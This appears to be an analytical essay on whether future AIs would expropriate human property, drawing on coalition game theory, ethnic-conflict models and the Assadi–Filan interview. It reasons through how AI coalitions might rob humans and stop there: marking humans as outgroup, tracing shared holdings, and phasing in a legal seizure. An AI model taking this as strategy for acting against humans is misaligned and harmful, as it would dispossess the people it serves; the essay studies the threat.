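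The deterrent disappears if the shares are different. If two AIs own 45 per cent each and humans own 10 per cent, the AIs can take the 10 per cent and finish with half each. Neither can then rob the other, so neither has a reason to hold back. Humans are also vulnerable if they are a single player with much less than any AI. The shares in a lasting division add up to one only if the smallest share appears an even number of times, so the poorest owner always needs another who is equally poor, and the human player would have none.

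Jordan also studied a version in which a coalition's power depends on its size as well as its wealth. When size matters enough, the larger coalition always wins, and wealth only settles ties. Rowat and Kerber report that with three players this game has a single stable set, made up of the three divisions in which two players each own half of the wealth and the third owns nothing. Starting from equal shares, two players can rob the third and stop there, because neither can beat the other alone.

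Geography would do little to hinder AIs that plan well, even if they had to bring their forces together before they could rob anyone. Jung tested this by placing players in separate regions, where only those in the same region could combine their power. When players look ahead, the lasting divisions of wealth are the same as without regions. When they do not, regions change which divisions are stable, and with four players and two regions there may be no stable set at all.

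Treating wealth as power would overstate how powerful humans are in the world of 2100 that Guive Assadi and Daniel Filan discussed. A pensioner's shares in a robot factory are worth a lot as long as others honour her ownership, but they don't let her command the robots. If AIs control the machines and do the policing, humans might own a quarter of all property and still have almost no power in the 2008 model's sense. Jordan's lasting division of a half, a quarter and a quarter would then not protect them.

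Selling property could weaken humans further. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), Jordan added production to the pillage game, so that resources could be worth more in somebody else's hands. Owners may still block a transfer that would raise output, because giving up the resources also means losing the power to insist on being paid. Humans who handed land to AIs in return for a promised income would face this problem. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) reports a similar result in a more general model, in which groups often resist changes that would make the economy more efficient because of the further changes that would follow. Humans who wanted to stay safe might therefore have to keep assets that AIs could use much better.

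### What the models leave out

None of these models contains a precedent in Assadi's sense. In the 2008 model, what happens after a removal depends only on who is left and how strong they are, not on whether anyone was robbed. Egorov and Sonin point out that models of this common type, in which behavior depends only on the current situation, cannot account for any effect of the past. But Grace and Assadi both say that a successful seizure changes what owners expect of one another, so the case in which three AIs remove weak humans and stop doesn't refute them. It shows that the AIs' balance of power can survive the seizure, which removes one reason for fear, but leaves open whether the seizure would damage their expectations of one another.

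The 2008 model and Jordan's original pillage games also treat the total prize as fixed. In both, theft never scares owners out of investing or leads others to refuse to trade with the robber, so a reputation for theft does the robber no harm. This makes robbery look more attractive than it would be in a working economy, where even a modest fall in output could cancel the gain from seizing a small human share.

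Whether power is fixed and known matters more for AIs than for the politicians in the 2008 paper. If three AIs have power 5, 4 and 3, the two weaker ones are safe only until the strongest grows past their combined 7, and an AI that can copy itself onto more hardware might do that quickly. Seizing human property could itself cause that growth. Suppose humans have little power of their own but own idle computers that would add 2.5 to the power of whichever AI ran them. If the strongest AI got them all, it would have 7.5 against the others' 7 and could remove both. If the AIs shared the computers in proportion to their existing power, the balance would hold. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* examines what happens when power changes with each member's share of the winnings and reports cases in which self-enforcement fails.

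The weaker AIs would therefore have to agree on how to divide the spoils before robbing anyone, and trust the strongest to honor the agreement. If they couldn't, they might leave human property alone even where the basic model predicts a seizure. This is probably the best argument for human safety that this kind of theory offers, but it depends on human property being large enough to upset the balance of power among the AIs, and on the AIs being unable to enforce the division.

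Treating humans as one player is also a simplification. Billions of people with different interests might find it hard to act as a reliable partner, and an AI could win some of them over by promising to leave them alone.

Finally, in the models, every coalition is equally easy to form. Rowat and Kerber call this anonymity, meaning that a coalition's power depends on how many members it has and what they own, not on who they are. In the case where humans have 2.5, two AIs team up with them against a third AI as readily as they would team up with another AI. If AIs found it much easier to unite against humans, who are easy to tell apart from AIs, the alliance with humans might never form, and humans would lose the protection that their power gives them in the models.

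## Can AIs agree to rob humans and stop there?

In the coalition models, two AIs team up with humans against a third AI as readily as they would with another AI. Critics of the precedent argument think this leaves out the decisive fact that anyone can tell a human from an AI. That difference can serve as a marker, a visible trait that is hard to fake or change and shows who belongs to a group. With a good enough marker, AIs might take everything humans own and still trust one another, even if the balance of power among them would not have kept the robbery from spreading to AIs.

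To rob humans and stop there, AIs would first have to agree on the line between humans and AIs rather than some other line. They would then have to prevent later coalitions from moving it to exclude some AIs too. The difficulty of reaching the first agreement may give humans no protection once AIs have reached it.

### The case for robbing only humans

*If Anyone Builds It* describes two AIs that agree on what each of them owns and promise not to take each other's property, though they can still trade. That agreement does not require them to recognize humans as the owners of most of the Earth's resources, if humans pose little threat and could not put up much of a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AIs could betray human owners and respect AI owners "without any tension or contradiction", much as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. They also think that a world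 where the law gives most property to owners who cannot defend it is unstable and will change, even if nobody can predict when or how.

The claim about consistency is hard to dispute. A rule that protects only AIs is as coherent as one that protects everybody, and many groups treat their members fairly and outsiders badly. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect all AIs to strongly prefer such a rule, which depends on how much humans still own. They have in mind a world where humans own almost everything. If humans owned 95 per cent of all property, and AIs seized it and divided it in proportion to their own holdings, each AI would become twenty times as rich. The gain shrinks as the human share falls. If AIs accumulate property over time, the temptation to expropriate humans is therefore greatest early on, when AIs probably still need human workers and have little experience of running an economy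 without them.

Katja Grace worries that a first seizure shows everyone how easily a majority can form. But she concedes that owners will draw a narrower lesson if an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else and no other boundary is as clear. They will then see the seizure as a special case and a good place to stop.

A clear boundary between humans and AIs also makes it safer to start a plot to rob humans. Conspirators normally have to sound out allies who may report them, but AIs hardly need to talk if they all expect their own side to join in. Grace therefore wants to avoid creating any obvious line where the law could stop applying. She thinks humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and that it would be terrible to give humans and robots separate laws from the start.

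Defenders of the outgroup reply reduce it to two conditions. A group gains by rigging property rules in its own favour if it has the force to impose them and a marker that lets its members act together against others without turning on one another. In the assumed world, AIs meet the first condition almost by definition, since they run the machines.

The second condition requires the marker to keep victims from joining the robbers and to keep the robbers from expelling one another. The distinction between humans and AIs does the first about as well as any distinction could. How well it does the second depends on what other distinctions AIs can draw among themselves.

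### Why the other AIs might let it happen

A seizure could succeed without most AIs taking part, as long as they didn't resist. Weingast analyses this with a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler decides whether to rob either group, and each group then decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. The ruler needs the support of only one group to stay in power, so resistance works only if both groups join in.

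Suppose that for each group, being robbed means losing 3 and resisting means losing 1. If the ruler robs one group, the other avoids losing 1 by staying out. The victims know this, so they don't resist either. The other group has a selfish reason to help only if helping now lowers its own chance of losing 3 later by more than about 33 percentage points.

When the same players meet repeatedly, two very different patterns can last. In one, both groups would resist any robbery, so the ruler never attempts it. In the other, the ruler keeps robbing one group with the other group's support, and nobody can do better by changing course alone. Weingast concludes that in a democracy, limits on officials survive only when respecting them is in the officials' own interest.

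A coalition of the strongest AIs could take the role of the ruler, with humans as the victims and weaker AIs as the group that is spared. The weaker AIs would have little reason to help humans, who could not help them in return. The strong AIs could also gain the weaker AIs' support by giving them a share of the seized property.

However, robbing one group is a stable pattern only while that group has something left to take. Humans who own property and produce nothing can lose everything only once. After that, the strong AIs would have to leave everyone alone or find another victim, and the weaker AIs would have to worry about being chosen. A heavy annual tax on human income fits the stable pattern better because it leaves the same victims in place. Weingast's game therefore gives more support to the idea that AIs could keep taxing humans than to the idea that they could take everything and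 stop.

### Why humans could not join the winners

Human groups that seize property often have trouble keeping other people from joining them. In *Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together*, the political scientist Fearon (1999) used this problem to explain why political parties in so many countries follow ethnic lines. "Pork" is American slang for government jobs, contracts and funds that politicians hand to their supporters. It can be divided, nearly everyone wants more of it, and whatever one person gets is lost to the rest. Property seized from humans would have the same features.

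If 101 people share a prize equally, each gets just under 1 per cent. If 51 of them use their majority to keep it for themselves, each gets almost 2 per cent. But the other 50 now want to join, and if they can do so by declaring themselves members, the group will soon grow back to 101. If joining requires giving something up, the group grows until a member's share is worth no more than what a new member must give up. In Fearon's example, if Chicago gave city jobs to anyone who was a Democrat, the party would fill up with people who wanted jobs. Ancestry is harder to change, so it is a better basis for deciding who gets such political benefits.

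He also cites colonial North America, where the English at first called themselves Christians and called African slaves heathens. But slaves could be baptised, and after about 1680 the colonists spoke of whites and blacks instead.

The economists Caselli and Coleman show in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict* (2013) that the prospect of losers joining the winners can prevent a seizure. In their model, a stronger group decides whether to seize a resource that everyone shares in peacetime. Seizing it wastes a fraction of everyone's income, for example on policing. Members of the weaker group can then pay to pass as members of the stronger one, and the stronger group holds back if it expects too many of them to switch.

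Suppose the groups are the same size, everyone earns 1, and the resource adds 0.5 per person in peacetime, for a total of 1.5 each. Seizing it wastes a tenth of everything. If nobody can pass into the stronger group, each of its members ends up with 1.8, so the group goes ahead. If passing costs 40 per cent of a person's income, the whole weaker group passes and everyone shares the resource again. Each original member of the stronger group then ends up with 1.35, less than the 1.5 they had in peacetime. With these numbers, the stronger group gains from seizure only if passing costs more than about two-thirds of a person's income.

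In general, let *n* be the stronger group's share of the population, *z* the resource per person in peacetime, *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub> the incomes of the stronger and weaker groups, *δ* the fraction wasted, and *φ* the cost of passing as a fraction of income. The stronger group seizes the resource only if *n* is less than 1 − *δ* and

*δy*<sub>A</sub>*n*/(1 − *δ* − *n*) < *z* < (1 − *δ*)*φy*<sub>B</sub> − *δy*<sub>A</sub>.

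The left-hand side is the smallest prize worth the waste, and the right-hand side is the largest prize that would not attract too many newcomers. This upper limit rises as passing becomes harder, and disappears if passing is impossible.

The markers that distinguish groups of people are often unreliable. Caselli and Coleman describe an experiment in which Ugandans tried to identify the ethnic group of strangers from digital images. Members of the largest group, the Baganda, recognised one another about 70 per cent of the time and mistook outsiders for Baganda about 20 per cent of the time.

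A human would find it far harder to pass for an AI that thinks much faster and runs on a computer. A digital copy of a human mind, which Assadi brought up in the AXRP interview, is the possible exception. Filan said he would still consider such a copy human, but if AIs accepted it as one of their own, humans could join the AIs' group by being copied.

If humans cannot join the AIs' group, AIs would lack one of the main restraints on human robbers. The remaining restraint is the wealth that the seizure itself would waste. Caselli and Coleman assume that everyone has an equal share of the resource in peacetime, whereas human property would already belong to humans. Adapted to that case, and with joining impossible, their condition for a profitable seizure becomes the familiar one: the fraction of all wealth wasted must be smaller than the fraction humans own.

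Caselli and Coleman also consider the case where the weaker group can fight back. A very large group may then tolerate a small one that takes more than its share, because each member of the large group loses little this way and would lose more in open conflict. This would favor a small population of human rentiers, provided they could still do serious damage.

These theories of markers also rest on a limitation that AIs may not have. Fearon assumes that a mass coalition has to define itself by a social category, because no politician could campaign on a list of thousands of names or hand out benefits from one. AIs with complete records of who owns what could work from such a list, so they could exclude humans without a marker. They could also exclude any particular AIs just as precisely.

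### Would AIs draw the line there?

Opponents of the outgroup reply point out that similarity doesn't determine who sides with whom. In both world wars, Germans fought the English, whom they closely resembled, and each side sought allies among peoples much less like itself. Assadi thinks AIs might form blocs that include humans, or rival blocs of AIs alone. He says the values of most leading models seem closer to his own than the average person's do, and he doesn't regard today's AIs as an alien culture.

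Fearon's theory supports him on this point. In a game that Fearon uses to explain political identities, everyone votes for a social category, and all members of the category with the most votes share $10 million. A category can win if its members all vote for it while everyone else fails to agree on an alternative, so in principle even political science professors could win in the United States. Fearon mentions that in Kenya two large ethnic groups, the Luo and the Kikuyu, failed to join forces to unseat a president from a third. People can therefore fail to coordinate along a dividing line that everyone recognizes.

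The same theory implies that established habits of coordination are hard to change, because nobody gains by switching alone. This may help humans for a long time if AIs start out in a system where all owners have the same rights, but it works against humans if they and AIs are already on opposite sides of other disputes.

Assadi's alternatives are also less comforting once humans are useless. A bloc of AIs would have little reason to take on human partners who could not work or fight. If the world split into rival AI blocs, humans would no longer be the common enemy, but each bloc might still seize the human property within its reach to help it win.

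Assadi adds that most possible divisions of the world, even natural ones, do not lead to war, and that wars rarely become wars of extermination. But AIs could take human property without a war. Caselli and Coleman cite a count of 58 ethnic civil wars between 1945 and 1999, and suggest that non-violent ethnic conflict may be much more common. In such conflicts, a dominant group may use its control of the state to take land, jobs and contracts for itself. Most human groups can hurt one another, trade and intermarry, so their record is weak evidence about a division in which one side owns a great deal, does no work and cannot fight.

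Having many possible dividing lines can even make robbery more likely. In *Remarks on the Initiation of Costly Conflict*, the economist Ray (2009) studied societies that can divide along several markers, such as class, religion or region. He found that this variety makes peace harder to keep when groups might fight over private goods that people can divide up, but easier to keep when they are competing over public goods.

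Suppose, for example, that three equally strong groups own 100 units of property between them, and any two could rob the third at a cost of 10 units. If only one pair could ever form, it would have no reason to attack as long as it already owned at least 90. If any pair could form, every pair would need to own at least 90 to remove the incentive to attack, which is impossible with a total of 100. So when several lines compete, humans are less certain to be the victims, but it is more likely that some group will be robbed.

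The example of the Germans and the English, and Assadi's points about rival blocs and the rarity of war, all concern how likely AIs are to choose to unite against humans. They give little reason to think that AIs that united would regret it.

### Would the line hold afterwards?

Fearon offers a better reason for AIs to hesitate. When an excluded group disappears, the label that united the winners covers nearly everyone, so it no longer helps anyone get a larger share. The winners then tend to split into new groups. Before 1953, Telugu speakers shared the Indian state of Madras with a large Tamil population, and differences among Telugu speakers mattered little in politics. Once they had their own state, they soon organised by caste, region and religion. Fearon thinks something similar happened in African countries after Europeans left, when people who had mobilised together as Africans began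 to compete as members of narrower groups.

AIs could also gain much more from robbing other AIs than from robbing humans. Suppose 100 equally rich and powerful AIs own 95 per cent of everything and humans own the rest. If the AIs rob humans and stop, each AI's share rises from 0.95 per cent to 1 per cent. If 51 of them rob humans and the other 49 AIs, each of the 51 ends up with almost 2 per cent.

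Robbing AIs would cost far more than robbing humans, because AIs could fight back and their work is valuable. But with these numbers, the 51 would do better by stopping at humans only if the fighting and lost output destroyed at least about half of all wealth.

AIs would be tempted to rob one another even if nobody touched human property, so something must already be stopping them. It could be fear of retaliation, the difficulty of agreeing on which AIs to rob, or a shared expectation that others will defend the victim. Robbing humans endangers AIs' own property only if it weakens one of these protections. Fear of retaliation might persist, because humans would have contributed little to it. The expectation that others will defend a victim is more fragile, and whether it lasts depends on how AIs interpret the seizure.

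Grace's concession applies only if no other division is as clear as the one between humans and AIs. There may well be such divisions among AIs, since copies of the same model are identical and models from different developers form distinct families. In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that training records would make it easier for AIs to tell how alike they are. An AI probably could not pass as a member of another family, so family would be a good marker for excluding losers.

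If AIs belonged to dozens of small families, no single family could seize power, and a coalition would need some reason to include one family and leave out another. But if one family held more than half of all power, its boundary would be an obvious next line between those who keep their property and those who lose it.

AIs would also have to agree on which rule the robbers had followed. Humans in this world are biological, weak and out of work, so robbing them fits at least three rules. Filan proposed one of these when he imagined AIs cutting out whoever does nothing useful. A rule that only biological owners may be robbed threatens no AI, but the other two threaten any AI that might one day be weak or idle. The robbers could try to settle this with a law that names humans and guarantees every AI's property. That would reassure the other AIs as long as they believed nobody could gather enough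 support to change the law again.

Assadi gives a historical example of discrimination that spread beyond its original targets. Martin Niemöller was a German Lutheran pastor, known for the verses about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. He supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews, as he understood the word. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi draws the lesson that you protect yourself by not violating others' rights.

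The example shows that someone can support persecution while being wrong about who will be persecuted. AIs are unlikely to be wrong about who is biological, but they could easily misjudge how others will treat an AI that works for humans or holds property for them.

Niemöller's case is much weaker evidence that fear of being next prevents a first seizure. He did not see the danger until it reached people close to him, and his earlier support had helped the regime. The precedent argument depends on AIs looking further ahead than he did.

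The ambiguity of the rule and Fearon's point about new divisions are the answers to the outgroup reply that bear most directly on whether AIs could stop at robbing humans. Niemöller's experience supports both, though it is a single case. None of this shows that AIs would turn on one another, but an AI could accept that humans are easy to single out and still doubt that it would be safe after helping to rob them.

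### Property that humans and AIs own together

Being able to tell AIs from humans doesn't make their property easy to separate, since AIs may own shares in the same companies as humans, sometimes through the same funds. Fearon's remark about men and women suggests why this could matter. He argues that coalitions competing for pork will never systematically divide families, even though sex is an obvious and nearly even division and many of his students picked it when they played his game of political identities. His reason is that households share their income, so a husband would bear part of what his wife lost to a coalition of men.

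Sharing a company ties owners together less than sharing a household does, because a company can keep separate accounts for each owner. Suppose AIs own 60 per cent of a company worth 100 and humans own 40 per cent. If the robbers cancel the human shares and the company keeps running as before, the AI shareholders' holdings rise from 60 to 100. So shared ownership can give AIs a reason to support the seizure, as long as somebody can easily separate the AI shareholders from the human ones.

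AIs that wanted to rob only humans may have to work to identify human property. Many people hold shares through brokers, pension funds and trusts, so a company's own register may list only an intermediary. A human who saw the danger coming could also ask a friendly AI to hold property in its own name and pass on the income. The property would then appear to belong to the AI, although the arrangement would depend entirely on the AI's honesty. The robbers could cancel every transfer made after a certain date, but that would also take property from AIs that had bought it from humans in good faith.

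Debts cause a similar problem. Suppose a human owns land worth 100 and has borrowed 60 against it from an AI lender. Robbers who seized the land and ignored the loan would take 40 from the human and 60 from the lender. They could spare the lender by taking over the debt, but then they would gain only 40. To rob humans without harming AIs, they would have to trace such claims through the whole economy.

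Some shared claims would give AIs more reason to seize human property. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggested a compromise in which the company that creates an AI gets a share of its earnings. If an AI owed a third of its wages to a human-owned company, cancelling that claim would raise its take-home pay by half.

Shared ownership therefore mainly affects how much a seizure costs and how many AIs it accidentally harms. A sudden, violent seizure would leave little time to work out who owned what, so many AI owners and lenders would have good reason to oppose it. A law that gave companies and courts several years to identify human holdings, pay off AI creditors and cancel the remaining human claims would avoid most of that harm.

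## Are humans to AIs what animals are to humans?

AIs that agree to rob only humans still know that they are robbing owners. In a stronger version of the outgroup reply, AIs never thought of humans as owners, so they could take everything humans have without showing anyone that owners can lose their property. Similarly, farmers who take eggs from their hens don't make their neighbours worry about their own property.

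### A hen's eggs and a city of mice

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people give animals legal protection only where it suits human values and tastes, as with the limited laws on pets and ecosystems. People did not respect the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored those of humans from other cultures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fast-thinking AIs to see humans as little more than statues. They say it would be a "joint hallucination" for such AIs to keep treating humans as the owners of almost everything on Earth.

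They also imagine a city founded with ordinary mice in charge. By law, the mice own most of the property, people must use it for the mice's benefit, and the mice make the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humans would end up with almost all the power, and that new laws would no longer give mice most of the property.

The mice in this city don't know that they own anything, so they can't complain, sue or sell. No human's own property depends on the mice keeping theirs, either. The example is good evidence that a legal title won't protect an owner for long if nobody powerful has a reason to uphold it. But it can't show whether AIs would have such a reason, because it leaves out the one Assadi gives.

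David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), made a similar argument about creatures that can reason. He imagined a rational species living among people but so weak in body and mind that it could never make them feel its resentment. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently but would not owe them justice, and that they could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold their possessions. According to *Hume on Resentment*, he restricted true society to rough equals, whose interests help to shape the rules of justice. *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises a related doubt about the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which assumes conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary, because those conditions may not hold for artificial persons.

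Hume thought property rules would have no place between such unequal parties because the stronger side never suffers any inconvenience from using its power. According to the precedent argument, AIs would suffer one, because expropriating humans would alarm other AIs. The masters in Hume's example act as a single group and have nothing to fear from each other. But he also described such a group splitting. He wrote that men in many nations had combined to deny women all property, but that women's charm and persuasion commonly enabled them to "break the confederacy" and share in society's rights. Humans would need some comparable way to win AIs over.

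### Why people don't trade with ants

Assadi's first answer is that animals cannot take part in an agreement. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the same point in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter "Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts". He wrote that nobody can make a covenant with beasts, because they don't understand speech and so can neither accept a right nor transfer one.

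Assadi takes his main example from Katja Grace (2023), who asked why people don't trade with ants. Grace disputes the usual explanation, that people are powerful enough to take whatever they want from ants, because most of what ants could offer is work, which people can't take by force. She guesses that a million ants might work for about $5 worth of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Ants could also clear out pipes and chase away other insects. People don't hire ants because they have no way to tell them what to do or that they would be paid. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so they won't face this obstacle.

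Grace argues that humans and AIs could make useful deals even if AIs think in concepts that humans can't grasp, because such deals need very few concepts. Even if all people could tell ants was to go somewhere else or die, both sides would gain. But she concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans can eventually, and that humans will then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people.

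Grace's argument is mostly about work, though, and the humans of 2100 have only property to offer, which AIs could take by force. Being able to talk saves humans from some pointless harm, but it doesn't make AIs respect their property rights. Suppose a human's land is worth 100 to an AI, and driving him off it would cost 2. If AIs regard him as a talking ant, the AI will pay him at most 2 to leave quietly. If they regard him as an owner, he can refuse low offers, and the price may come close to 100.

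In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein draw a similar distinction between rights for AIs. They expect little benefit from a right against needless harm, which people already grant to some animals, and much more from the economic rights they propose. Likewise, AIs that gave humans only a right against needless harm could keep them fed and unharmed while taking everything they owned.

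### Pigs and the fear of being next

In the AXRP interview, Filan accepted that animals can't follow a contract, but thought they understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, since they kill other animals all the time, and hogs, cattle and horses sometimes kill people. Filan replied that many animals do people no harm. Assadi thought that chickens, at least, are harmless only because they are weak, and that chickens the size of dinosaurs would certainly kill people. Humans in the assumed world could do better than animals by respecting AIs' lives and property. Assadi thinks his argument would be much weaker if humans went around killing AIs instead.

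Filan then raised a more serious objection. According to the precedent argument, AIs will spare humans because each AI worries about how stronger AIs will treat it. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the weaker party keeps the rule, so it should apply to pigs too. People should spare pigs because they worry about how AIs will treat people, but they still eat pigs.

Assadi gave two answers. The first was that people want pigs in particular, because almost nothing else is as good to eat, whereas AIs would gain very little from the matter in human bodies, since most of what humans control lies outside them. This is a fair reason to expect AIs to want human bodies less than people want pork, but it doesn't help human owners, whose property outside their bodies is what AIs might want.

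He also answered that most people have never considered that AIs might one day treat them the way they treat animals, while AIs will know from the start that more AIs are coming. He wondered aloud whether he should go back to being a vegetarian. Filan was fairly sure that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian than the general public, but said that most of them still aren't.

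Those people do expect stronger minds to arrive, and most of them still eat animals, which counts a little against the precedent argument. But they have little reason to think that eating animals now will affect what AIs do decades later. By contrast, if an AI helped to rob humans, the AIs it deals with every day would see it.

### Amazon and the ice cream seller

Filan also suggested that AIs may develop forms of cooperation as far beyond humans as contracts are beyond ants. Humans seem to be the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if they had already found every important way to cooperate. More advanced AIs might see humans as very laborious to talk to and as having developed cooperation only as far as the joint-stock company.

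Filan's clearest example was an accurate simulation of another agent. Assadi agreed that he would love to run a possible business partner through a thousand scenarios to see whether the partner would defraud him. He thought this might also work on humans, for instance with digital copies of their brains. If simulating AIs were much cheaper, AIs might stop employing humans, but he didn't think a difference in cost would be reason enough to exclude humans from the property system.

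He then compared Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and he might still not understand them after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't expropriate him. Assadi concluded that people keep the rights they can understand, even if others use far more complicated ones, as long as both started in the same property system. Filan thought this was good evidence that few differences in skill are as large as the one between people and ants, but not that AIs will never become that much more skilled than people.

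Human law gives Assadi some support, because it doesn't make ownership depend on ability. LPE Project's *We Treat Animals as Legal Objects* notes that all humans are legal persons, however intelligent or talented. It also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, which files lawsuits on behalf of captive chimpanzees and elephants, had yet to win a case. A person of low intelligence can own a house as securely as anyone else, but even the cleverest chimpanzee owns nothing. Ownership seems to depend more on where lawmakers draw the line than on a creature's intelligence. But humans drew this line around themselves, and AIs might do the same.

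Human rentiers would also find it harder than a man with an ice cream cart to tell whether their property had been taken. He can see whether his cart is gone, but much of their wealth would be in shares of companies run by AIs. They would be more like an ice cream seller who has put his savings into Amazon stock. He can't tell whether the directors are cheating him, so he relies on auditors, regulators and courts that can. AIs managing a company could issue themselves new shares or move its profits elsewhere in ways no human could follow, without denying that humans were owners. Or they might leave property in humans' names but put a guardian in charge of it, as courts do for children who inherit money.

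### Who would stop Amazon?

If Amazon did send people to take the seller's cart, a state much stronger than Amazon would stop them. Hobbes thought that without a government, any reasonable suspicion voids a promise to do something later, and that such a promise binds only if a "common Power" over both parties can force them to keep it. The officials and voters who control the state today also have far more in common with the ice cream seller than with a giant company, and they have possessions of their own to worry about. In Assadi's world of 2100, AIs would presumably do the policing and judging too.

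Thompson begins with a model in which humans still act as the state. If an AI steals, they can fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. When the AI expects a harsh enough punishment, it prefers to buy what it wants. Most of his paper concerns AIs too powerful to punish in these ways. He notes that economists have found people cooperating without a state in a huge variety of settings. This is less encouraging for rentiers, because people in those settings can often withhold something that others will want later.

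The Amazon example shows that property can be secure despite a huge difference in skill when somebody stronger than both parties protects it. The state would stop Amazon from robbing the seller, and other AIs might likewise stop a stronger AI from robbing a human. But Assadi still needs to establish that they would, because the example assumes a willing protector.

In the AXRP interview, Assadi compared AIs policing one another with what the United States should have done about the white settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. By his account, the Cherokees had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and their treaties with the federal government showed that they understood the rights at stake. Filan pointed out that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president, Andrew Jackson, who broke with those treaties. Assadi thinks removing the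 Cherokees was a mistake that harmed the United States. But although the Cherokees could negotiate and understood the rules, they lost their land once the government that should have protected it sided with the settlers.

### Why it matters that AIs start out under human law

Assadi contrasts Amazon and the ice cream seller with Tasmania in the early nineteenth century, which he considers the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. By his account, the Tasmanians had been isolated for about 10,000 years, had lost most of their technology, and had no authorities Europeans could negotiate with. The settlers, who had never shared a property system with the Tasmanians, killed many of them and sent the few survivors to a penal colony.

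By contrast, Assadi expects AIs to come to depend on human property law during the decades when they still work beside humans, rather than jump from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to benefit from it. Filan suggested in the interview that the gap in ability might one day be as large as it was in Tasmania, but only after humans and AIs had shared a property system for a long time, and Assadi agreed.

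Assadi also argues that respect for property doesn't come from human instinct. Hunter-gatherers have much the same instincts as people who live under modern property law, yet they oblige skilled hunters to share what they kill and sometimes murder those who refuse. AIs could therefore learn to respect property without having human feelings. But they could also stop respecting it, so starting under the same law protects humans only if something keeps AIs committed to that law.

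The analogy with animals might fail because AIs would have acquired much of their property from humans. An AI that buys land or shares from a human in 2080 owns them only because the human had the right to sell them. If AIs denied that humans had ever been owners, they would cast doubt on the ownership of much AI property. A farmer can deny that his hens own anything without casting doubt on his ownership of his barn, because he didn't buy it from them.

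AIs could instead declare that humans had been owners until a certain date and then stopped, which would keep earlier sales valid. But every AI would see that a majority had taken away some owners' status. Unlike taking eggs from a hen, this would be robbing a particular group of owners, and AIs would have the usual reasons to wonder whether the same could happen to them.

The city of mice shows why a shared legal system is not enough to protect the mice's property. Its humans and mice live under the same law from the first day, but nobody has come to rely on what the mice own. If people had spent fifty years buying houses from mice and lending money against mouse-owned land, they would have much more to lose by declaring that mice can't own anything.

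AIs may depend less over time on titles they acquired from humans. At first, most of what they own will have come from human sellers and employers. After a century of building things and trading with one another, they may own little besides land that ever belonged to a human, and they could pass a law confirming their titles to that land. Humans would probably be safer if both groups kept using the same land registers, stock exchanges and courts, because AIs could not then neglect the records without risking their own claims. If AIs moved their business to a separate system, they could stop enforcing the old records, which no AI would need any more, without ever deciding that humans were not owners.

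## Would AIs protect human owners because each AI will one day be obsolete too?

An AI that no longer needed the old land registers might still have a reason to honour them. Newer AIs will probably do its job better one day. It will then be obsolete, meaning that its work is no longer worth buying, and it will have to live on its savings. Humans in the assumed world have already reached that point. Assadi's best answer to the outgroup reply is that AIs expecting to become obsolete too cannot safely accept a rule that lets the strong rob obsolete owners.

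### The A, B and C AIs

In the AXRP interview, Assadi imagined three kinds of AI: weak A AIs, middling B AIs and very capable C AIs. All three kinds work, while humans, the weakest group, do not. If the stronger AIs robbed humans, the A AIs would notice that they were now the weakest group.

Filan thought the robbers could stop at cutting out those who contribute nothing. Assadi replied that the A AIs will eventually become obsolete too, followed by the B AIs and then the C AIs. He compared the robbers' rule to the slogan "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which would hurt anyone who plans to retire.

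The argument from future obsolescence answers Filan's objection that a productive AI has little in common with an idle human. The AI only has to expect that it will one day share the trait that made the human a target. The argument also applies to AIs that are too strong to rob today, because their strength will not last.

This argument requires an AI to care about its own future and to have savings worth protecting. An AI that spent each day's wages on making paperclips, and did not care who owned them afterwards, would have little to fear from obsolescence.

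### Humans as the retirees of a digital world

Hanson makes an earlier version of the argument in *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where digital emulations of human brains, called ems, do nearly all the work. Humans could keep substantial wealth because they originally owned everything from which that economy grew, and Hanson calls it a reasonable hope that they will become its retirees. He argues that people today do not kill retirees and take their property partly because that would threaten legal and financial systems on which everyone relies, and partly because they have social ties to retirees.

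Today's workers also expect to retire, whereas Hanson concedes that ems do not expect to become human. He argues, however, that ems retire too and are then vulnerable in similar ways. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* puts a long-lived em's useful career at perhaps a century of experienced time, after which it must retire to a slower speed. Humans and retired ems would look rather alike to working ems, since both are slow, uncompetitive and low in status. This similarity protects humans if working ems want to keep the slow safe, but if they decided to rob the slow, both groups would suffer.

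The comparison with pensioners is less reassuring than it seems. Working people could pass a law taking every pensioner's savings. They don't because they will grow old themselves, they care about their parents, and older people have enough accumulated power to make the attempt difficult. AIs without affection for humans would have no equivalent of caring about their parents, and humans' power might become less of an obstacle as AIs got better at organising. The prospect of becoming obsolete would restrain AIs only if they saw an idle human and an obsolete AI as the same kind of owner.

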